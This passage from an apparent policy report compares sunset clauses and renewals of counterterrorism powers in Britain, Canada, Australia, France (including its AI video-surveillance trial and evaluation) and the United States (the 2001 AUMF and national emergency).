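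Five years earlier, an MP had asked whether the longer term would bring a thorough review or the measures would go through "on the nod". The minister, James Brokenshire, replied that he would "certainly anticipate a considered review". Fewer renewals did not make Parliament take this one more seriously.

Attendance is still a crude measure of scrutiny. The 2003 figure counts only speakers, and others may have listened. More importantly, a well-attended debate can be poorly informed, as the early renewals of Section 215 showed. In a 2009 debate on 28-day detention, Baroness Neville-Jones said she could not support a change on the basis of a short debate "uninformed about the current terrorist threat", a problem that higher attendance would not have fixed.

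Much of the real scrutiny also takes place outside parliamentary debates. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has held inquiries into control orders and detention. Britain also has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who reports on how ministers and police use these laws. Lord Carlile, appointed reviewer in 2001, took it as given that the country needed special terrorism laws, while David Anderson, who served from 2011 to 2017, asked whether each power was necessary and proportionate. Reading a report like Anderson's may do more to help members judge these powers than a longer debate would.

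Low attendance can be reasonable. All the main parties supported TPIMs in 2016, the measures affected very few people, and the home secretary had imposed six new ones in the previous three months, which suggests the government found them useful. PSA Parliaments accepts that Parliament may have been right to continue them. A better test than attendance is whether members had evidence that the power worked and whether the renewal process could have changed anything. The 2016 renewal fails both parts of this test because the committee got no such evidence and the opposition had already agreed.

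### TPIMs in 2026

Parliament renewed the powers again in 2021, until December 13, 2026. A third continuation order, published on November 27, 2026, extends them past that date. Each renewal can last up to five years, so the powers could last until December 2031, twenty years after Parliament first approved them.

The latest TPIM order attracted little notice. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) describes the draft in an information paragraph. The committee can give an order special attention on several grounds, including that it raises important political or legal issues. In that report it did so for three sets of rules, including one on a database of private rented housing, but not for the TPIM order.

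Few people are now subject to these measures. Jarvis (2026), the security minister, reported in *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* that two notices were in force on November 30, 2025, both against British citizens. In the preceding three months, the government had issued no new notices but had extended one, revived one and relocated one suspect. In October 2025, a court sentenced one person to 15 months in prison for four breaches.

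By comparison, the police made 255 terrorism-related arrests in 2025, excluding those linked to support for the banned group Palestine Action, according to the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025 (accessible)* (2026). The department describes conviction in court as one of the most effective ways to stop terrorists. A total of only two notices might mean that ministers keep TPIMs for the rare suspect who is dangerous but cannot be prosecuted, or that the country could manage without them. The official threat level, which was "severe" in October, does not show which is true, because it measures the danger and not what TPIMs add.

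The power has meanwhile expanded. A 2026 law broadened the definition of weapons that a notice can prohibit, so that police can restrict suspects' access to bladed articles, as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 counter terrorism and national security factsheet* explains. A 2023 law also lets ministers impose similar measures on people suspected of acting for hostile states.

The former judge Rupert Jones succeeded Jonathan Hall as independent reviewer in November. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) is dated November 16, eleven days before the order came out, so Jones had no real chance to influence this renewal, and the next may be five years away.

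### Canada's lapse and restoration

After the September 11 attacks, Canada passed its Anti-terrorism Act in just over two months. Two of its powers were so unusual that Parliament set them to expire in early 2007 unless both houses voted to extend them. Investigative hearings let a judge compel someone to answer questions about terrorism, even if they were not accused of anything. Preventive arrest let the police briefly detain someone to stop a suspected attack, after which a judge could impose conditions on the person's release.

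The Act also required a full parliamentary review after three years, but Forcese (2008), in *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, found that the review failed to prepare members for the vote. A committee in each house studied the Act, but both reported years late. The Commons committee changed much of its membership between hearing most of the evidence and writing its report, which contained nothing useful on several controversial subjects. Neither committee had much influence on the debate of February 2007, which Forcese describes as "acrimonious and at times simplistic".

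The Commons then voted against extension by 159 to 124, and both powers lapsed. The debate was poor, as were the British debates that preceded renewal. The result differed because Canada's Conservative government had no majority, so the opposition parties, including the Liberals who had introduced the powers in 2001, could outvote it. This fits the model in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, in which key legislators decide the outcome.

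Prosecutions for terrorism continued without the two powers. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee argued that this showed the police had not been "unable to act" (openparliament.ca). Some of the best-known trials are poor evidence for this claim, because Momin Khawaja, convicted in 2008, and the group known as the Toronto 18 were arrested while the powers were still in force. Saïd Namouh's case is better evidence, because police arrested him in September 2007, six months after the powers lapsed, and he was convicted of terrorism offenses in 2009.

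Court records would not show every effect of the lapse, because preventive arrest is meant for cases in which the police do not yet have enough evidence to charge anyone. But Canada had hardly used the powers. The police never used preventive arrest before 2007, and the government sought only one investigative hearing, in connection with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight, and never held it. Losing the two powers was therefore unlikely to do much damage, and we can learn little from the lapse about what would happen if a country lost a power it relied on.

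Parliament restored both powers in April 2013, again with a sunset clause. The Conservatives had won a majority by then, and the final Commons vote came nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing. Two days before the vote, Canadian police arrested two men over a plot to derail a passenger train, without either power. In 2015 Parliament made preventive arrest easier to use and let the police hold people for longer.

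### Australia's monitor and his recommendations

In 2002 the Australian government proposed letting its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, detain and question people to gather intelligence about terrorism, even if they were not suspects. The original bill would have applied to children as young as ten and allowed indefinite detention, in successive two-day periods, without contact with family or friends. After more than a year of debate Parliament passed a milder version, which limited detention to seven days.

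The opposition agreed to it only after the government accepted a three-year sunset. One opposition member predicted that Parliament would judge the terrorist threat afresh "when we come back in three years time". *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) calls the clause a "spoonful of sugar" that made the powers acceptable and achieved nothing else. This view is very close to Berman's paradox, but it undervalues the sunset if the clause also helped to win the seven-day limit.

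When the three years were up, a parliamentary committee recommended renewal for five more years. Parliament chose ten.

In 2012 Bret Walker, the first Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, published a detailed review of ASIO's questioning and detention powers. The monitor is an outside lawyer with a job similar to the British reviewer's. Walker found the questioning power effective and its safeguards impressive, and recommended keeping it. He rejected the detention power, which ASIO had never asked to use, because nobody had shown him a situation, real or hypothetical, in which detention was the only way to achieve the power's purpose.

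Walker made nine recommendations for improving the questioning power, six of which would have constrained it. According to Blackbourn and McGarrity, Parliament adopted three of the nine:

- It dropped the rule that ASIO could use questioning only as a last resort.
- It widened the offenses for people who disobey a warrant.
- It removed a power to use lethal force against someone trying to escape being taken in for questioning.

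Only the last of these was a constraint, and a narrow one. Parliament also kept the detention power.

In 2014, well before the ten years were over, Parliament extended the powers again, to September 2018, with the government citing the worsening situation in Iraq and Syria. The same law ordered a second review by Walker's successor, Roger Gyles, and then a third by a parliamentary committee. Blackbourn and McGarrity suspect that Parliament wanted several reports so that it could choose among them. The greater threat since 2012 was a fair reason to review the powers again, but not a reason to dismiss Walker's objection that other powers could serve every purpose of detention.

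In 2008, Forcese recommended that Canada follow Britain and Australia and have an independent expert report before each parliamentary review. He expected a credible evaluator to be hard to ignore, but Australia's parliament ignored Walker's report for years, since no rule required it to act on the report or even answer it. The British government could not ignore the Law Lords' ruling without openly defying the country's highest court.

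Gyles and the parliamentary committee also recommended abolishing the detention power. Parliament briefly extended it twice more, then followed their advice and repealed it in December 2020, eight years after Walker had found no use for it. The same law let ASIO question people about espionage and foreign interference as well as terrorism, and lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14.

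## French emergency powers and trials of algorithmic surveillance

France has twice made temporary security powers permanent since 2015. In July 2021, its Parliament removed the end dates from powers that came from the state of emergency and from a trial of automated searches of communications data. AI analysis of surveillance video, introduced for the 2024 Paris Olympics, is still officially a trial. It lapsed in March 2025, but Parliament revived it and then extended it to the end of 2030. The law that created the video trial required an evaluation from the start, which makes the trial a good case for studying whether a planned review changes what legislators decide.

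### The state of emergency of 2015 to 2017

On the night of November 13, 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency. He used an April 1955 law, written during the Algerian War, that lets the government declare an emergency for only twelve days. Parliament must vote for any extension and set its length.

The emergency let officials do things that normally require a judge. Prefects, who represent the state in each region, could order searches of homes at any hour, ban demonstrations and close meeting places. The interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to twelve hours a day if he had serious reasons to think that their behavior threatened public order and security, even if he did not suspect them of terrorism. Within weeks, he put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest during the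 Paris climate conference. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the orders it examined.

Parliament extended the emergency six times, in November 2015, in February, May, July and December 2016, and in July 2017. The May 2016 extension narrowed the measure by leaving out the power to search homes. On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, Parliament extended the emergency for six months and restored the power to search homes. The attack took place while the emergency was in force, which was evidence that its powers could not prevent such attacks, but it also made ending the emergency without a replacement very hard to defend politically.

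The replacement was a counterterrorism law that President Emmanuel Macron signed on October 30, 2017, two days before the emergency ended. It carried four powers into ordinary law, all limited to preventing terrorism:

- Prefects could set up security zones around events.
- They could close places of worship for up to six months if preaching there incited terrorism.
- The interior minister could forbid a suspect to leave a town and require daily visits to a police station.
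- The police could search a suspect's home, but only with a judge's permission.

Like Britain's TPIMs, these powers were milder than the ones they replaced. They were due to expire on December 31, 2020, and the government had to report on them to Parliament every year. In December 2020 Parliament postponed the sunset to July 31, 2021, because the government argued that the pandemic had left no time for a full debate. A law of July 30, 2021, made the powers permanent. The Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, struck down a clause that would have extended from one year to two the time ministers could restrict people released after terrorism sentences.

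### Algorithms that search communications data

The Intelligence Act of July 2015, passed before the November attacks, allowed a technique that the French press calls "black boxes". An intelligence service designs a program to look for patterns of communication that may reveal a terrorist threat. The prime minister authorizes it after an oversight commission gives its opinion, and the program then runs on data from phone and internet companies. It examines who contacts whom, when and from where, but not what they write. The program doesn't identify anyone, but if it finds a match, the prime minister can authorize the service to learn who the person is.

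Like the American phone program, the algorithms search the data of people whom nobody suspects, though the agency sees only the matches. Parliament set an end date of December 31, 2018, and asked the government to report six months before then. Parliament later changed both dates, and from 2017 the same laws changed the end dates for the algorithms and the former emergency powers.

| Law | End date for the former emergency powers | End date for the algorithms |
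|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Not yet in ordinary law | December 31, 2018 |
| October 2017 | December 31, 2020 | December 31, 2020 |
| December 2020 | July 31, 2021 | December 31, 2021 |
| July 2021 | None | None |

Parliament had good reason to pass the first extension in October 2017, because the first algorithm began work only that month and there was nothing to evaluate. By 2020 three were in operation. In 2021 the government asked Parliament to make the programs permanent, arguing that the algorithms had proved useful and that they needed more data to work well. Parliament accepted both arguments and let the programs analyze complete web addresses, which can reveal what a person reads. A trial that had shown only that the narrow version was too weak would have justified a second trial, this time of the broader version. Parliament instead made the broader version permanent before anyone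 had tested it. What the algorithms had detected remained largely secret, so outsiders could not judge whether they had been useful.

Courts set the firmest limits. In October 2020, in a case brought partly by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state may use this kind of automated analysis only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is real and present or foreseeable. A court or independent body with binding powers must be able to check that this condition is met. The 2021 law therefore sends the matter to the Conseil d'État whenever a prime minister wants to overrule the oversight commission.

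After the technique became permanent for terrorism, Parliament began to add other purposes. A July 2024 law extended the algorithms to foreign interference, as a new trial until 2028. In 2025 Parliament tried to add organized crime, but the Constitutional Council struck that down in June, as the Syndicat des avocats de France (2025), a lawyers' union, reported.

### The rules of the Olympic video trial

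Since 2003 the French Constitution has allowed laws to contain experimental provisions that are limited in purpose and duration. The Olympics law of May 19, 2023, used this method for AI video surveillance. According to the Sénat, the upper house, the law gave a legal framework to surveillance that transport companies and towns were already conducting on uncertain legal ground. The data-protection authority, CNIL, had said in July 2022 that only a specific law could authorize such surveillance.

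The government argued that there were too many images for people to watch. The national railway company, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to monitor them. Software could alert them to a possible danger and leave the decision to them.

The law allowed this only to protect sports, recreational and cultural events, and the transport serving them, when the events were especially exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. It banned facial recognition, any other biometric identification, and links to other databases of personal information. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. A prefect had to authorize each use, for at most a month. Operators had to delete any retained data by the trial's end date, March 31, 2025, which made part of the rollback automatic.

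CNIL called even an experimental deployment a turning point that would help define the role of AI in general. The Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023), a coalition of civil-liberties groups, asked the Constitutional Council to strike the trial down as mass surveillance. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld it with a reservation. Under the law, a prefect "may" end an authorization when its conditions no longer hold, and the Council read this as a duty to end it immediately. This makes the review trigger strict, but it still depends on a prefect noticing that the danger has passed.

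The national human rights commission, CNCDH (2024), saw the trial as a new stage in a public surveillance system that began with a 1995 law and had grown to an estimated 90,000 cameras. It also worried that staff tend to follow a computer's recommendations, so the person meant to control the software ends up carrying out its suggestions.

### What the evaluation found

The Olympics law required a report to Parliament three months before the trial ended. A decree assigned the report to a committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux. The committee had one group of independent members and another from the services using the software. The independent group included two deputies, two senators, experts chosen by CNIL and by a technology academy, and specialists in civil liberties. The committee had to cover technical performance, practical effects, civil liberties and public opinion. Its members visited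 control rooms before, during and after the Games, questioned the operators and the software companies, and heard from La Quadrature du Net.

The committee had about nine months, and it settled its list of indicators on July 25, 2024, the day before the Games opened. It also depended on users for figures, and the Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the tool. Nearly all the evidence concerned Wintics's software, because only the city of Cannes tested the other product. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) gives separate results for the eight events that the software could look for.

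| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | Generally satisfactory, with errors from shadows, branches and animals |
| Person or vehicle going the wrong way | Generally satisfactory |
| Crowd too dense | Generally satisfactory, but some operators set the threshold very high |
| Sudden crowd movement | Too few alerts to judge |
| Abandoned object | Uneven, with many false alerts |
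| Weapon | Uneven, and tested only in Cannes |
| Fire | Very poor; confused fires with vehicle lights and illuminated signs |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor; once mistook a sidewalk for a person |

SNCF's results for abandoned objects show that even correct alerts may rarely be useful. During the Olympics the software raised 270 alerts, of which 168 were false. Of the 102 correct ones, 81 were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 useful alerts. The Paris transport operator, RATP, counted 1,569 correct alerts of all kinds and 516 false ones, and its staff passed 14 to the security control room. At the Cannes film festival the system raised 37,194 alarms, none of which required anyone to go and look. Later that year the software in Cannes detected a weapon at the Christmas market, a blunt sword that someone had won at a fairground stall.

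The small number of interventions does not prove that the software was useless because, as the committee pointed out, an operator who checks an alert may help prevent an incident without sending anyone. The Games were also a poor test, since the many police officers, soldiers and volunteers present would have noticed most dangers themselves. The software helped most where there were too few officers to watch an area but enough to reach it quickly, as on an uninhabited island near the rowing venue. Results in Cannes improved over the year as staff chose better cameras and adjusted the settings, although the software did not learn from use.

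The committee found no breach of the law or the Constitution in the trial, but it warned that people might get used to such surveillance. It concluded that the trial did not "in any way" allow a general judgment on the value of AI video surveillance, because it had covered only certain events and very few products. It declined to say whether Parliament should abandon the trial, extend it or make it permanent, a decision it considered political.

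### A lapse and two extensions

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. According to a brief by La Quadrature du Net (2025), the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on April 24, 2025, because it had no connection, even indirect, with the original bill. The Council did not rule on the surveillance itself. The trial had already expired on March 31, so the sunset took effect without Parliament deciding to end the use of the software.

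The next attempt to extend the trial used the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. In the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a deputy defending the extension argued that every account of the first trial showed it had been too short. The extension would end before the 2030 Games, which the deputy thought appropriate because a trial should not go on forever, and legislators should evaluate the tool and drop it if it proved useless. In December 2025 the committee rejected *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), which would have ended the trial a year earlier. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), opponents asked the full house to refuse the extension altogether, and one said that some towns were already using such software illegally. The evaluation committee had heard similar reports,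 and an expiry date does little to stop towns that ignore the law.

The Winter Olympics law revived the trial until December 31, 2027, with a new evaluation due that September. Within months, the government proposed another extension in a broad public-order bill known as RIPOST. On May 20, 2026, the Sénat debated prolonging the trial and widening its scope (Sénat, *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates*, 2026). The article on the trial was then dropped from the bill in the Assemblée nationale, and deputies moved to restore it. One of their amendments, published by the Assemblée nationale, would extend the trial to December 31, 2030, and change 2027 to 2030 in the law's paragraph on the evaluation.

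Parliament passed the bill in July. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on August 14 but struck down several provisions, as reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The video extension remained in the law as Article 50. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the police can now also use the software around buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. A ministerial order will list the buildings. Authorizations can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat continues.

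La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the technology, concludes that surveillance could become almost permanent in some places. This is plausible, because the duty to stop when the danger has passed has little effect at a site that the law describes as permanently exposed. The group calls the process a "strategy of small steps" that prevents a real public debate. Parliament debated each step, but none of those debates was about whether France should have this surveillance indefinitely.

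### Whether the evaluation made a difference

Supporters have given different reasons for extending the video trial. The deputy who defended the Winter Olympics bill said the first trial had been too short to show what the technology could do. In an amendment to the RIPOST bill, the right-wing UDR group in the Assemblée nationale described the software as operationally useful. Legislators should have asked for a better trial if the first was inconclusive. If it succeeded, they should have kept the uses that worked, such as detecting intruders on railway tracks, and dropped fire detection unless better software was available.

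The first reason is the stronger one. The evaluators said that they could not reach a general verdict and that most tests had lasted only a few days. The Conseil d'État had recommended an 18-month trial, but Parliament allowed 15. More time would not solve every problem, because the committee could hardly count the dangers the software missed without a complete record of what had happened in front of the cameras. Operators could measure this by staging incidents, such as leaving bags in a station, and counting how many the software found. The 2023 decree listed the subjects of the evaluation but set no level of performance below which the trial would count as a failure. Under such rules, a bad result can pass as unclear and lead to an extension, just as a good one would.

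Ugo Bernalicis, an opposition deputy, had predicted this in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023). He suspected that, whatever the study found, the government would justify making the trial permanent by saying that "on the ground, everyone says it works". The interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, interrupted to repeat the phrase. The trial has not become permanent so far, but as Bernalicis expected, the users supported it, and almost all the RATP and SNCF staff whom the Comité d'évaluation met wanted to keep the software. On September 25, 2024, four months before the report, the Paris police chief, Laurent Nuñez, told deputies that he strongly favored renewal and would push for it. By 2026 Nuñez was interior minister and responsible for the RIPOST bill.

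The evaluation may have influenced the form of the extension more than the decision to extend. RATP had told the committee that it wanted to use the software beyond special events, with standing authorizations for some areas. The committee had also found that the software worked better when it stayed in place longer. The RIPOST law moves toward both wider use and longer deployment. These are reasonable lessons from a trial, but they make the tool more useful to the police without answering the objection that people will grow used to it. Opposition deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to keep the software out of political and union demonstrations, arguing that a measure presented as exceptional for the Olympics was becoming lasting.

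Parliament passed the latest extension more than a year before the second evaluation was due, so lawmakers could not consider its findings. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the government would reappoint the evaluation committee.

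## The American war authorization and national emergency of September 2001

On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks, Congress voted to authorize military force against those responsible, and President George W. Bush declared a national emergency. Both measures were still in force 25 years later. The war authorization has no expiry date. The emergency ends every September unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed it 25 times. Congress has not had to vote to keep either measure, so both are useful to compare with the surveillance and detention powers that legislators did have to renew.

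### How the authorization spread

The Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against any nation, organization or person he determines planned, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those who did. Bush had also asked for the power to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression, but Congress refused. According to Lauenroth, legislators thought these limits on targets and purpose were enough, and that they could revise the law whenever necessary. Barbara Lee, the only House member to vote against the AUMF, warned of an open-ended war.

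Legislators apparently did not consider a sunset, although they had precedents. Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact* (2015) counts ten earlier war authorizations with end dates, almost a third of the total. Congress limited the 1983 Lebanon authorization to eighteen months and the 1993 Somalia authorization to about five.

Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump all read the AUMF as covering al-Qaeda's "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in it. They relied on this reading to use it against al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, al-Shabaab in Somalia and eventually Islamic State (ISIS). Bomboy (2026), in *Looking Back*, cites a Brown University study that by 2021 had found at least 22 countries where presidents had acted under the AUMF, including Libya and the Philippines.

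ISIS was the hardest group to fit within the law, since al-Qaeda had publicly disowned it early in 2014. Legislators had been discussing a revised AUMF for more than a year when American air strikes on ISIS in Syria began that autumn. The campaign was popular, but the leaders of the House and Senate chose not to hold a vote on it, so Obama relied on the 2001 law. Lauenroth thinks this suited Congress, whose members could share the credit for the campaign and avoid the blame if it went wrong. Vladeck, in *Bonus 99*, likewise says that Congress, by leaving the text unchanged, acquiesced in the shift of war powers to the president.

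Courts rarely limited whom a president could attack, because they generally treat such choices as political questions, but they were stricter about detention. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court accepted that the AUMF authorized the army to hold an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, but required the government to let him contest his detention before a neutral decision-maker.

### The Iraq authorization and its repeal

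In October 2002 Congress passed a second authorization, to defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq". Bush used it for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and, as an article in Lawfare recounts, for the occupation that followed. According to Just Security's *Putting AUMF Repeal Into Context*, Obama later cited the authorization as a secondary basis for the campaign against ISIS, and Trump cited it for the 2020 strike that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general.

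Congress tried several times to limit or repeal it.

| Year | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Senate (55–45) and House (227–186) vote to bar hostilities against Iran that Congress has not authorized | Trump vetoes the resolution |
| 2021 | House votes for repeal, 268–161 | Senate holds no vote |
| 2023 | Senate votes for repeal, 66–30 | House holds no vote |
| 2025 | Both houses pass the annual defense bill with repeal included | Repeal becomes law in December |

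Reason's *Senate Finally Revokes the President's Authority To Bomb Iraq* reported the Senate's 2023 vote to repeal the 2002 Iraq authorization and the authorization for the 1991 Gulf War. The 2025 defense bill repealed both. By then, the 2002 authorization had outlasted Saddam Hussein's government by more than 22 years.

Congress put the repeal in the defense bill, as leaders had done for Section 702, so a president who wanted to keep the old authorizations would have to veto the whole bill. The votes are again little evidence of what members thought of the measure itself. *House passes $893 billion defense policy bill with war powers repeal* (Shane, 2025) reports that only a handful of Democrats supported the House version, because of unrelated disputes over social issues. The repeal shows that a permanent measure can end without a sunset, but this one ended only after it had lost most of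 its practical importance.

### The 2001 authorization in 2026

The AUMF of 2001 was still in force in September 2026. Bomboy notes that the government has recently cited it to justify detention at Guantanamo Bay and strikes on ISIS in Nigeria, and that a repeal bill introduced in December 2025 has made no progress in the House. Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations have stretched it "beyond any reasonable interpretation".

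Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, considers the law much less important than it was. The United States now holds few detainees, and some terrorist threats have faded. Congress has also approved and managed the fight against terrorists by other means. Presidents also increasingly rely on Article II of the Constitution, which makes them commander in chief, and say it lets them use force without a statute.

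The war with Iran shows how far this last argument can go. Trump has not cited the AUMF for it. In June 2026 both houses voted for the first time to end the conflict (Murray, 2026, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*), but the war continued. In July the House passed a resolution to stop it until Congress authorized it, but the Senate rejected that resolution 50 to 49 on September 24 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*). The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress permits them to continue. That rule is a kind of sunset, but it had not ended this war three months after the June votes.

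### An emergency that the president renews

Bush's emergency declaration, Proclamation 7463, expanded the president's power to mobilize troops and the National Guard. Nine days later he declared a separate emergency, which lets the government impose sanctions on people and groups it designates as terrorists. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs both. According to a presidential message published by The American Presidency Project, an emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress.

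This is a real sunset clause, since the emergency lapses unless the president renews it, but the president also holds the powers and can renew them just by signing a notice. Trump signed the latest notice in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*), giving as his reason that "the terrorist threat continues". The previous year's notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025), used the same words. In his 2025 message to Congress, *House Document 119-88*, Trump added no evidence about the threat and did not explain why he still needed these particular powers.

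Other emergencies have lasted longer. In November 2026 Trump renewed one that President Carter declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) gives as a reason that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". That wording is odd because the United States had fought Iran that year.

The act was supposed to make Congress review emergencies too. Every six months, each house must meet to consider a vote on ending each one. For the emergency of September 14, 2001, that requirement had come due 50 times by September 2026, and there is no sign that either house has ever voted on ending it. Congress went more than 40 years without voting on whether to end any emergency. The first vote came in 2019, after Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border. Both houses voted to end it, Trump vetoed their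 resolution, and the House failed to override him.

Under the 1976 act, the two houses of Congress could originally end an emergency by majority vote, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot take back a statutory power in this way and must pass a law, which the president can veto. The ruling left the president's emergency powers in place but made it harder for Congress to end them.

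| Measure | If nobody acts | Who can keep it going | How Congress can end it against the president's will |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMF of 2001 | Continues | Nobody needs to | Two thirds of each house override a veto |
| Emergency of September 14, 2001 | Lapses within a year | The president alone | Two thirds of each house override a veto |
| A power with an ordinary sunset, such as Section 702 | Lapses on its end date | Congress, with the president's signature | Either house declines to renew it |

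A president who wants to keep the emergency powers can hold them almost as securely as those in the permanent AUMF. In the worked example's terms, r, the chance that an unneeded measure ends, depends on whether presidents will give up power voluntarily. The chance q that a needed measure lapses is close to zero, because the president can prevent it with one signature. By that arithmetic, even a low r makes such a sunset slightly better than no end date. But Berman's paradox is worse here, because legislators who accept a broad power for the sake of its end date will not even get to vote on renewing it.

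### Lauenroth's case for a sunset

Lauenroth argues that sunsets would have narrowed both war authorizations. He applies the actual votes on Iraq to a hypothetical law with an expiry date. In 2021, the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the authorization of 2002. If it had been due to expire that December, the same majority would have ended it by refusing to renew it, whatever the Senate or the president wanted. In 2020, the majorities that voted to limit hostilities with Iran could have renewed the authorization with a clause excluding Iran. Trump would then have had to accept the limit or lose the authorization.

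This comparison assumes that members would have voted the same way with more at stake. Those who opposed Trump in 2020 could expect a veto, so their votes carried little risk. Letting a war authorization expire is a bigger step, so members might have been more cautious. The assumption is more plausible for 2021, when President Biden supported repeal and the authorization was no longer the main legal basis for any operation.

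The argument is weaker for the AUMF of 2001. Lauenroth accepts that if it had been about to expire in 2014, political pressure to renew it would have been overwhelming, because the war in Afghanistan also depended on it. He expects that Congress would have rewritten it at that point. But legislators' main complaint at the time was that the law did not clearly cover ISIS, so a new text would probably have added ISIS. That would have been more honest than stretching the old text, and members would have had to answer for their votes, but the new law would not necessarily have been narrower. Congress might also have renewed the law without rewriting it. Human Rights First claimed that Congress refined the Patriot Act's temporary powers at each sunset date, but most renewals of Section 215 changed only the date.

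A president who relies on Article II may not need the authorization. To reassure people who feared a sunset, Human Rights First pointed out that the president could still defend the country against an imminent threat if the AUMF lapsed. But a lapse would do less to restrain a president who read Article II more broadly. Congress has had more success restraining presidents by controlling money. Goldsmith testified to the U.S. House of Representatives in 2021 that Congress had used funding conditions to force presidents to change their missions in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993.

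One objection to a sunset is that Congress may fail to renew a power the country needs. Congress regularly fails to pass even the annual spending bills, and Lauenroth admits that shutting down a vital security power could do far more harm than closing the national parks. But he argues that renewal requires only what democracy always requires, a majority in favor. The framers of the Constitution deliberately made it hard to pass laws, and he sees no reason to ask less of laws on war and surveillance than of others. He also suggests that legislators consider whether an end date should fall near an election, when voters have more influence, or far from one, when members may deliberate more calmly.

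The appeal to majority rule is incomplete because a sunset lets a minority end a law that most legislators support, as Lauenroth partly acknowledges in a footnote. Half the House can block a renewal, and so can 41 senators by filibustering. Sections 215 and 702 both lapsed despite broad support for keeping them in some form. A short automatic extension while negotiations continue would reduce this risk, though it would weaken the pressure to agree.

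### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, who had called in September 2001 for a two-year limit on emergency legislation, later proposed giving minorities this power on purpose. In a 2004 article, *The Emergency Constitution*, he suggested letting a president act alone for only a week or two after an attack. A simple majority in Congress could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. He called this a "supermajoritarian escalator".

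At the top step, 21 senators or 88 members of the House could end an emergency, so the president would need the support of much of the opposition. He is unlikely to get it unless the danger is plain to almost everyone. Even some comfortable majorities would fall short. When Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, 61 percent of voting House members and 66 percent of voting senators were in favor, which would be enough for Ackerman's second step but not his third.

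The rule makes a measure easier to end, whether or not people still need it. A fifth of the Senate could demand unrelated concessions, much as House conservatives did in 2026 when they sought a ban on digital currency. In the worked example, rising majorities do better than an ordinary sunset only if the increase in r is more than 1.25 times the increase in q.

Minow (2006), in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*, admires the aim but doubts that the plan would work. Her first objection is that Ackerman would put the rule in an ordinary statute, so Congress could repeal it by a simple majority when the time came for a vote of 70 or 80 percent. A filibuster might raise the threshold in the Senate to 60 percent, but that is still well below 80. A constitution can protect such a rule better. South Africa's requires 60 percent of the National Assembly for every extension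 of a state of emergency after the first.

She also points out that the executive controls information about the threat and can hide abuses, so a skeptical minority may not know what to object to. The secret phone-records program supports her point. A higher threshold would have stopped those renewals only if enough legislators had been suspicious without knowing the facts.

Minow also doubts that fear fades on schedule, and cites the Patriot Act renewal of March 2006 as evidence. Ackerman's rule requires only a fifth of either house to calm down, not the whole country, but Minow saw little independence among the Democrats then in opposition.

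She disagrees most with treating terrorism as an emergency at all. The threat has no obvious end, so she thinks the country needs rules that protect both safety and rights and that it can live with indefinitely. The 25 renewals since 2001 support her on this point, because a president can truthfully say every September that terrorism still exists. For a lasting danger, an end date is useful only if those voting on renewal ask whether the particular power still helps, not just whether the danger remains.

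## Intelsat's interim agreement and proposals for a time-limited AGI project

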